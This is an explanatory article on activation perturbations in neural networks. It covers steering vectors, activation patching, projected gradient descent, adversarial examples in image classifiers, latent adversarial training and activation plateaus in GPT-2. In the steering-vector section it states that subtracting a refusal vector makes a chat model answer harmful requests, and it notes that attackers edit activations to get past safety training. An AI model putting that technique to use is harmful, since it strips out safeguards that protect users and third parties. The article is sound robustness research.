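# On-manifold and off-manifold activation perturbations, and what robustness to each buys

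## Activations, perturbations and what counts as a reachable state

An activation perturbation is a change to the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability alter an activation to find out what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Engineers alter activations to change how a model behaves without retraining it, and attackers do the same to get past safety training. Some developers also alter activations during training, hoping to make the model harder to attack.

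Some altered activations could have come from an ordinary input, while others exist only because somebody edited the network while it ran. An on-manifold perturbation leaves the activation inside the region that ordinary inputs fill, known as the activation manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it outside. The difference matters for safety because the user of a deployed model normally controls only the text. If a model misbehaves in a state that no text produces, that user may be unable to exploit the fault, but somebody who holds the weights still can. Researchers disagree about whether hardening a model against altered activations also hardens it against adversarial text.

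### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per position. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 36.

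Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In a simplified form of the notation in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of attention and m(ℓ) is the output of the feed-forward network, which takes h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) as its input. Unrolled, the state after any layer is the initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

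An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and token position. The term usually refers to a state of the residual stream, but it also covers the output of a single attention head. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to one activation carries into every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Attention also spreads the change to later positions.

### Choosing a perturbation

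To perturb an activation h, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, replaces h with h + δ, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Researchers generally limit the length of δ with a perturbation bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Without a bound, the perturbation is close to meaningless, since h + δ could be any vector.

A sensible ε depends on the model and the layer, because activations differ greatly in length. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) scales ε to the distance between one token's activation and the next, making δ one fifth as long. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) perturbs the stream at layer 2 and measures the response as the distance between the second-to-last layer's perturbed and unperturbed states.

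**Random noise** is the simplest choice, with each coordinate of δ drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In a space of 2,880 dimensions, such a vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction (the typical cosine is about 0.02), so noise mostly tests a model's average sensitivity and reveals little about its worst case.

**A steering vector** is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v, formalised in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), is to take the mean activation over prompts that show some property and subtract the mean over prompts that lack it. Subtracting a refusal vector built this way makes a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise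 decline.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define the encoder's coefficients for an activation x as z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where the rows of D are the dictionary's directions, each of length one, and R penalises using many of them at once. Adding a row of D to the residual stream is steering. Replacing x with its reconstruction zD is also a perturbation, with δ equal to the reconstruction error.

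**Activation patching** replaces part of an activation in one run with the corresponding part from another run, to test what that part does. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the Colosseum run with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component matters for producing it. Here δ is the difference between the component's activations in the first two runs. Both activations came from real prompts, but a run with one component from the Eiffel Tower run and everything else from the Colosseum run may not match any prompt.

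Zhang and Nanda also found that the kind of perturbation can change the conclusion. Some researchers corrupt the second run by adding heavy Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, while others swap in a different landmark. In GPT-2 XL, factual recall appeared concentrated in feed-forward layers around layer 16 when they used noise. That peak was barely visible when they swapped names, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise had put the model into states it never reaches in normal use, but they called their evidence for this tentative.

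**A worst-case perturbation** is the δ within the bound that does the most damage. The researcher picks a loss that is high when the model misbehaves, such as the probability it gives to a harmful reply, and looks for the δ that maximises it. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a small random δ, run the model and compute the loss.
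2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Then return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

(The attack increases the loss, but it is still called "descent" because maximizing a function is the same as minimizing its negative.) The search can miss the true maximum, so a model that withstands it may still have a weakness inside the bound. The shrinking in step 3 limits only the length of δ, so it doesn't keep h + δ near activations that a real input would produce.

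### Four meanings of "on the manifold"

Authors use "manifold" for at least four different objects, and a perturbation can count as on-manifold for one and off it for another.

The strictest definition of the reachable states is **the exact set of states that inputs produce**. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window accepts finitely many prompts, so the reachable states at each layer are isolated points. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, two different prompts give different states at the last token, and that this remains true after training. In the paper's tests of about five billion pairs of prompts, no pair gave the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

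Mishra and colleagues call everything between these points "holes", and they prove that steered activations almost surely land in one. An activation nudged by a billionth would almost always land in one too. The weakness of the exact reading is that it puts a harmless rounding error in the same class as a drastic edit.

Which states are reachable also depends on what counts as an input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, showed that someone who can choose any embeddings, not just those of real tokens, can reach any state. A modern transformer layer normalises its input, so it has the form g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), and because the normalised vector LN(x) has bounded length, so does f(LN(x)). Reaching a target y requires an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem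 it has a fixed point, which is the required x. Stacking layers preserves the result. Jiang and Haghtalab caution that their result does not directly cover attacks through prompts, where every embedding has to come from the model's fixed list.

Under a looser definition, an activation is input-reachable if some real input produces an activation within a stated distance of it. Nikolaou and colleagues use such a tolerance in their algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations. The algorithm still works when the error at each position is less than half the gap between the two closest candidate tokens.

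Finding the nearest input is much harder for an arbitrary state. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text whose activations in Qwen3.6-27B point in a requested direction. When the targets were activations from real passages it had not seen, the model reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64, after the average activation was subtracted. A search through ten million tokens of existing text reached 0.60. A cosine of 0.87 still leaves an angle of about 30 degrees, and it ignores differences in length. Because every target came from a real passage, a perfect match existed each time, so a failed search for an input is weak evidence that no input exists.

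Some authors define the manifold statistically, as a high-density region of the activation distribution. When a model processes a lot of ordinary text, its activations concentrate in some parts of the space and leave others nearly empty. Under this definition, being on the manifold is a matter of degree and depends on which text counts as ordinary. Nobody knows the true density, so researchers estimate it, either crudely from a mean and a covariance matrix or by training a generative model on activations.

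In the sense closest to geometry, a manifold is **a low-dimensional surface**. Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and that those for colours lie on a curved sheet organised by hue and lightness. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. They concede that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. In this sense, a perturbation is off-manifold if it moves the activation away from the surface, and on-manifold if it stays on the surface, even in a region that text rarely produces. A straight line between two distant points on a loop cuts across the middle, so moving directly from one real activation to another can leave the surface on the way.

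In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) show that an activation can be on-manifold in one sense but not another. They measured the mean and covariance of real activations in three language models and drew artificial ones from a Gaussian distribution with the same statistics. The artificial activations were on-manifold by mean and covariance but almost surely outside the exact set. Real activations generally grow longer as they pass through a layer, but the artificial ones often shrank. A threshold on growth separated the two with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997 at each model's best layer, where AUROC is the chance that a random real activation grows more than a random artificial one.

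A state can also be input-reachable without being typical of ordinary text. Some of the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues recovered were strings of random tokens. Their states are exactly input-reachable, since a prompt produced them, but there is no reason to expect them in the region that ordinary text fills. Adversarial prompts can also produce such states, so a defence that covers only typical activations may miss states that an attacker can reach with a prompt.

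### States that further training can reach

Everything above assumes fixed weights, but training changes which state each input produces. A state is drift-reachable if the original weights do not produce it but the same model does after further training.

Kunda and colleagues give the link between drift and perturbation. Let s be the strength with which one adds a small, already trained update to the model's weights. For an input x, the new activation is

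h′(x, s) = h(x) + J(x)s + r(s)

where J(x) is the rate at which the activation changes with s, and the remainder r(s) is at most a constant times s². For a small update the remainder is negligible, so changing the weights has nearly the same effect at that layer as adding the vector J(x)s. That vector varies from prompt to prompt, and Kunda and colleagues average it over a dataset to get a single steering vector. A perturbation that looks artificial for today's model may thus approximate the ordinary state of tomorrow's.

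*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examines such movement in an 80-layer model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It tracks how activations encode quantities such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. On text the tuned model had not written, the encoding directions stayed roughly where they had been, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one quantity. On its own output the cosines were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38, although the curves the activations traced mostly kept their shape. These results show that training moved the states, but not that the original model could never have reached the new ones from some other text, which the definition of drift-reachable requires.

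To be useful, a claim that a state is drift-reachable needs a tolerance for what counts as the same state and a specified amount of training. If only exact matches count, almost any weight update makes nearly every state a new one, and with unlimited training a model could presumably be pushed into almost any state.

### What to ask of a perturbation experiment

Every experiment that perturbs a model's activations raises two questions. Is the perturbed state reachable, by an input or by further training, and in what sense? And what does the model gain by being robust to it?

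Latent robustness means keeping the intended behaviour when someone perturbs the activations directly, and input robustness means keeping it when an adversary can choose only the input. Latent robustness implies some input robustness. If a model behaves well under every perturbation δ of length up to ε at some layer, it also behaves well on every input whose activations at that layer lie within ε of the ones tested.

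In practice, training a model to withstand perturbations in a ball around an activation does not guarantee robustness to adversarial prompts. Projected gradient descent tests only some points in the ball, so it cannot certify all of it. An adversarial prompt may also produce activations well outside the ball. It may contain extra tokens, which add positions to the residual stream, and a δ applied to the existing positions cannot imitate that. If robustness to unreachable states helps against prompts at all, it must do so indirectly, by changing what the model learns in training. It could also protect against people who can edit activations or against the model's own drift.

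## Image classifiers attacked along and away from the data

The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers applied it to inputs rather than hidden activations. In 2013 two groups independently found that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Some researchers attributed these errors to rare pockets of image space that training misses, while others thought networks were too close to linear. By 2018 it had become popular to explain them geometrically, on the view that natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values, that a classifier learns to classify images correctly on that surface, and that an attack succeeds by moving an image off it.

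There was little direct evidence for this claim, and one group had found adversarial examples on the surface itself in a toy problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the claim in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

### Searching for attacks on the image manifold

Telling whether an attack leaves the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues built one dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so its manifold is everything the drawing program can produce. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the network had to classify as male or female). They approximated the manifolds of these three datasets by training a generative model on each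 class. The model's encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, and its decoder, dec, turns a code back into an image.

A standard attack changes the pixels of an image x by a δ chosen to maximise the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the classifier and y the correct label. No pixel may change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack instead changes the image's code z by a ζ chosen to maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), where dec is the decoder, again with a limit of 0.3 per coordinate. Since the decoder generates images of only one class, an altered 8 should still be an 8, even if the classifier labels it differently.

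The on-manifold attack worked, though its adversarial examples were much harder to find. It made changes a person can interpret, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the standard attack added what looked like random noise. For each standard adversarial example on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image that the drawing program could produce. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They reason that if training has made the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold, the loss has no slope along it, so the gradient must point away from the manifold.

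They also trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared each network's test error with its vulnerability to attack. With more data, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of standard attacks barely changed unless the network had been trained on adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training. For plain fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% regardless of test error. Attacks built on one network were much weaker when tried on another. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their success rate fell from 80% or more to, in some cases, 10% or less, but the success rate of on-manifold attacks still tracked test error.

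Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", the ability to classify new images from the same source. This is partly true by definition, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible test image that the network gets wrong. Their experiments also showed that a deliberate search for such images succeeded more often when the ordinary error rate was higher. Training on on-manifold examples also improved accuracy, most clearly on FONTS with few training images. The benefit shrank where the generative model was poorer, and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST.

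### A weight that training never touched

A classifier with two inputs shows why moving off the data can be so effective. Suppose the training points are (1, 0), labelled positive, and (−1, 0), labelled negative, and the classifier is the sign of x + 10y, which gets both right. The data lie on the x-axis, and moving (1, 0) to the boundary takes a step of 1 along that axis but only 0.1 perpendicular to it, to (1, −0.1).

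The weight of 10 on y is left over from initialisation. The loss gradient for that weight is proportional to y, which was 0 for every training point, so training never changed it, and more points on the axis would not change it either. Weight decay would reduce it by shrinking every weight a little at each step. At 1% per step, the weight on y falls from 10 to 1 in about 230 steps, while the data keep pushing the weight on x back up. Adversarial training adds points with nonzero y, such as (1, −0.1), to the training set, which gives the weight on y a gradient.

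The robustness of the point (1, 0) depends on which moves the attacker may make. Huang (2026) builds a general theory around this dependence in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. The "escape energy" of a data point is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it to the decision boundary along an allowed path. For (1, 0), it is 1 if paths must stay on the axis and about 0.1 otherwise.

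Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a class of real networks. They assume that:

- the network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, and computes N(x) = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x);
- gradient descent trains the weights wᵢ and leaves the uᵢ fixed;
- every training point lies exactly in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ dimensions that the data never enter.

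The part of each wᵢ that points into those ℓ dimensions stays at its random starting value. At any point in the data subspace, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the slope of N in the unused directions is at least √(kℓ/2md), where k is the number of neurons active there. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, the slope is at least 0.35, however long training lasts.

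Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a small step flips the answer, because a steep slope does not guarantee it. The length of the step they construct depends on the network's output, which grows much more slowly with d than the length of a typical input does. The step's direction is the same for every input (up to sign), because it comes from the initial weights. This second theorem holds only when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, it covers networks of at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof technique, and the bound on the slope doesn't require it.

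The theory suggests two remedies, weight decay and smaller initial weights. Cutting the initial variance from 1/d to about 1/d² reduces the slope in the unused directions to at most 1/√d. In experiments with three-layer networks, including one on handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions, attacks off the data subspace needed larger steps when the initial weights were smaller, but attacks within it were almost unaffected.

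Real images only approximately satisfy the assumptions. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 216 directions out of 3,072 account for 95% of the variance. The images still vary a little along the remaining directions, so the weights for those directions get some training signal.

That signal may even make matters worse. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training produces steep slopes away from the data. They propose that the decision boundary first moves close to the image manifold and then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep slope perpendicular to the manifold lets the dimples stay shallow, which makes the images easier to fit. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average distance from test images to the boundary did drop in the first few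 epochs and then leveled off. If this account is right, smaller initial weights are probably not enough, since training would recreate the slopes.

### Revisions to the image results

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, challenged the idea that leaving the manifold is the main problem. They attacked networks by changing an image's pixels or its code in a generative model, and trained networks on one kind of attack or both. The table gives the share of images each network still classified correctly.

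| Dataset | Trained on | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
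| ImageNet | On-manifold attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Robustness to one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other. Training with on-manifold attacks raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, but lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10.

We can't tell from the table which kind of attack is stronger, because a small change to a code can change many pixels by a lot. For a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues set the same limit on pixel changes for both attacks and restricted each to 500 directions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 12% when the attack used the directions in which images vary most, and to 22% when it used those in which they vary least. However, a flat 500-dimensional space approximates the manifold much more loosely than the ten-number codes of Stutz and colleagues, and it surely contains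 many images that look unlike any in the dataset.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region that a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class spread over about 10. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Similarly, the positive class in the two-input example is an entire half-plane, although its data lie on a line.

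Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured dimension partly reflects how little a sample has to change before the network becomes confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples are still mostly noise and spread over nearly every dimension.

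The leading robust classifiers still depend on adversarial training (training on attacks), according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). The paper reports that synthetic images and internal representations from diffusion models, a type of image generator, both make that training more effective. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes training a small classifier on a diffusion model's frozen features, which takes less compute. This classifier resists some attacks but is less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

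### Hidden layers stay fragile after adversarial training

All these attacks change the image. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, asked whether adversarial training also protects a network's hidden layers. They wrote the network as g(h(x)), where h(x) is the activation at layer i, and searched for a worst-case δ to add to h(x). To bound δ, they measured how much ordinary image attacks changed the activations at that layer. Most hidden layers were more fragile than the input. Accuracy under attack generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

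They then fine-tuned the networks on image attacks and attacks on one hidden layer together. For comparison, they gave the same networks extra training on image attacks alone. Two epochs of the combined training raised accuracy under image attack on CIFAR-10 from 47.1% to 53.8%, and accuracy on clean images from 87.3% to 87.8%. Accuracy under attack also rose on the other datasets:

- from 22.7% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100;
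- from 54.6% to 60.2% on SVHN, a set of house numbers;
- from 17.5% to 22.0% on a reduced ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell by two points;
- from 93.8% to 94.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where there was little room to improve.

Random noise in the hidden layer, in place of a worst-case δ, gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 (47.0%).

Reported robustness of this kind often falls under stronger attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, re-tested 49 published models with four attacks each and found that all but one were less robust than reported. The robustness of Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 53.0% to 49.1%. That of an earlier model trained only on image attacks fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, leaving a gap of about five points between the two.

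This is evidence that latent robustness can improve input robustness. The method doesn't check that an image could produce h(x) + δ, but training on such states still helped against image attacks. However, the networks had already been adversarially trained, and the fine-tuning also included image attacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hidden-layer attacks alone would be enough, which matters for the researchers who later applied latent adversarial training to language models.

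### Pixels and tokens

An attacker can set an image's pixels almost freely. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 8 levels out of 256 in either direction. This gives 17 choices per value, or roughly 10^3780 images around each original. Nearly all of them are off the manifold, but all are valid inputs, so off-manifold robustness in image space protects against attacks that are actually possible.

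This link mostly doesn't hold for language models. No token lies a tenth of the way from one embedding to the next, and almost every small perturbation of an activation falls in one of the holes that Mishra and colleagues describe. If a language model had a weakness like the weight on y, a prompt attacker could exploit it only if some sequence of tokens moved the activation in that direction.

Working backwards from a hidden state to an input is also harder for text prompts than for images. Kumari and colleagues built an image attack that first finds a damaging hidden state and then adjusts the pixels to approach it. On CIFAR-10 it was about as effective as the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 47.5%, compared with 47.4% for the standard attack. This is possible because an attacker can adjust pixels in small steps along a gradient, whereas someone writing a prompt has to swap whole tokens.

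The size limit does not carry over to chatbots either. In image research, a small bound on δ ensures that a person still sees the same picture, but someone trying to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot does not need to keep the prompt close to an innocent one.

The problem of untrained directions may well carry over to language models. If ordinary text never moves a layer's input in some direction, training does little to correct the weights that respond to it. Edits to activations can then expose flaws in those weights that prompts may never reveal. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of editing activations, including replacing them with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

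## How language models respond to real and artificial activations

Most small changes to a language model's activations barely affect its output, even when the changes are random and produce activations that no prompt produces. How robust the model is depends on the starting activation and the direction of the change, and researchers disagree about what causes this robustness.

### Plateaus around real activations

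Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured the effect in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per position. Each trial had three steps:

1. Run the model on ten tokens of web text and store the residual stream at the last token, just before the second layer.
2. Move this activation in some direction. In one version of the test the activation rotates and keeps its length, so the size of the perturbation is an angle.
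3. Run the remaining layers and compare the result with the original run. The main measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and grows as they separate.

Each trial rotated an activation in a random direction. The starting activation was either real or artificial, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The KL divergence began to rise at once from an artificial activation, but from a real one it barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by two-thirds of its own length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

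Part of the plateaus' flatness comes from measuring the effect of a perturbation with KL divergence. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations at the end of the model, where no later layer could correct the perturbation, and the KL curve still looked like a step. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations after the last layer. With that measure, a plateau appears as a gentle slope followed by a steep rise, but real activations still tolerated larger perturbations than artificial ones.

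*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) examines the states between two real activations. Janiak and colleagues took pairs of prompts with last-token activations A and B, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and raised α from 0 to 1. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. A state a quarter of the way from A to B doesn't come from any prompt, but the later layers produce nearly the same output from it as from A. Janiak and colleagues call the areas on either side of the jump stable regions. When two prompts differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed steadily, and they concluded that both activations probably lay in one region.

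Training produces these regions. In models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to α. The jumps grew sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, though later tests did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to the feed-forward layers. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant while the activation moved from A to B removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant hardly affected the curve. A version of the model without layer normalisation had nearly the same plateaus as the original. Each feed-forward layer responds weakly to changes near a real activation and strongly to changes near a boundary, so the effect builds up gradually as each layer pushes an in-between activation a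 little further towards one side.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of attracting basins, regions towards which successive layers pull nearby states. They found that real activations lie in a cluster of distinct basins, and that steering moves an activation from one basin to another.

### Do real directions matter more?

In a second test, Heimersheim and Mendel started from real activations and varied the direction of the step. Steps towards another real activation took effect at shorter lengths than steps towards an artificial one. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 prompts, using real activations with a typical length of about 56. On average, the final layer changed most steeply at a step length of 20.6 towards a real activation and 26.2 towards an artificial one.

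Heimersheim and Mendel had hoped to use such sensitive directions to find the features a model computes with, but their comparison had a flaw. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that a step from x towards a target t, in the direction t − x, removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new, and removing content tends to disturb a model more than adding it. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves x out. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to his 2024 post with Mendel saying that he is less confident in the result on directions. This does not affect the finding about plateaus, because that test used only random directions.

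Perturbations with the covariance of real activations still changed GPT-2's output more than isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and isotropic noise mostly falls where they vary little. The two-input classifier with the untrained weight showed the opposite pattern, as it was ten times as sensitive off the data as along it. GPT-2 does not seem to have that problem on average, but it could still be highly sensitive in particular off-manifold directions.

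### Error correction, or simply good training

Heimersheim and Mendel went looking for plateaus because a theory had predicted them. A feature, in this theory, is a property such as "this text is in French" that the model stores as a direction. The theory holds that models store many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. Thousands of directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ of length one, the activation is x = Σ fᵢdᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

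x · dⱼ = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

Interference is the total error that other active features add when a network reads one feature. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that about 100 of roughly 20,000 features are active at once. If the feature directions were random, two would typically overlap by about 0.036, and 100 active features of strength 1 would add an error of about 0.36 to every reading. A network that computes with these readings across many layers has to keep the errors from accumulating, for example by ignoring readings below some threshold.

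Such a threshold would also produce plateaus, because a random perturbation of length 5 changes a typical feature's reading by only about 0.18. A step of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 5. An artificial activation is not a sum of a few features, so many of its readings may already be close to the threshold, where a small change can move them across it.

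In a comment on the post, the researcher Lawrence Chan argued that none of this requires superposition. A model that performs well must give similar answers to similar inputs. For example, if it answers an exam question correctly whichever worked examples are in the prompt, its answer must stay the same despite small differences in the activations. Plateaus should therefore appear wherever training has made the model accurate, and there is no reason to expect them around activations that never arose in training. Chan explained sensitive directions by noting that a model reads information along particular directions, and most random steps barely move an activation along any of them.

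Heimersheim replied that this makes plateaus unsurprising but doesn't explain how the network produces them. He had also checked whether the effect arises when the model converts its final state into probabilities. The difference between real and random directions disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers in between had to be responsible. He agreed that the results could not show whether the model uses superposition.

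The two accounts are compatible, because Chan's is about why training would favour plateaus and Heimersheim's is about the mechanism. Most of the evidence so far fits both. For example, plateaus appear during training and sharpen with scale, as one would expect if models were getting better at correcting errors or if they were right more often.

### A test that separates features from mixtures

Error correction in superposition makes one prediction that Chan's argument does not. If the network lets single features through and suppresses interference, it should respond more strongly to one feature's direction than to a blend of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response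 passed a threshold. They modelled the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ|fᵢ · v|ᵖ)

where the fᵢ are now the candidate feature directions, each wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to one of them, and F is a function of the total. The exponent p is what the experiment estimates. If p is 2, a mixture takes effect at the same size as a pure direction, once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger too.

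The dividing line is p = 2 because the sum is then a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions. It therefore cannot single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means between matched prompts ("He ran home", "She ran home") | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
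| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Differences between randomly paired prompts are the most demanding control, because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. The result for matched prompts held in five other models. As the directions were rotated away from the originals, p fell steadily towards 2.

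The effect is small. With an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 6% larger than a pure direction to have the same impact. The true exponent may be higher, because the candidate features only approximate the model's real ones, which are unknown. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true features.

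Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or that the network might map small off-manifold perturbations back to the manifold without treating individual features specially. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, because when they searched for directions that maximise p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

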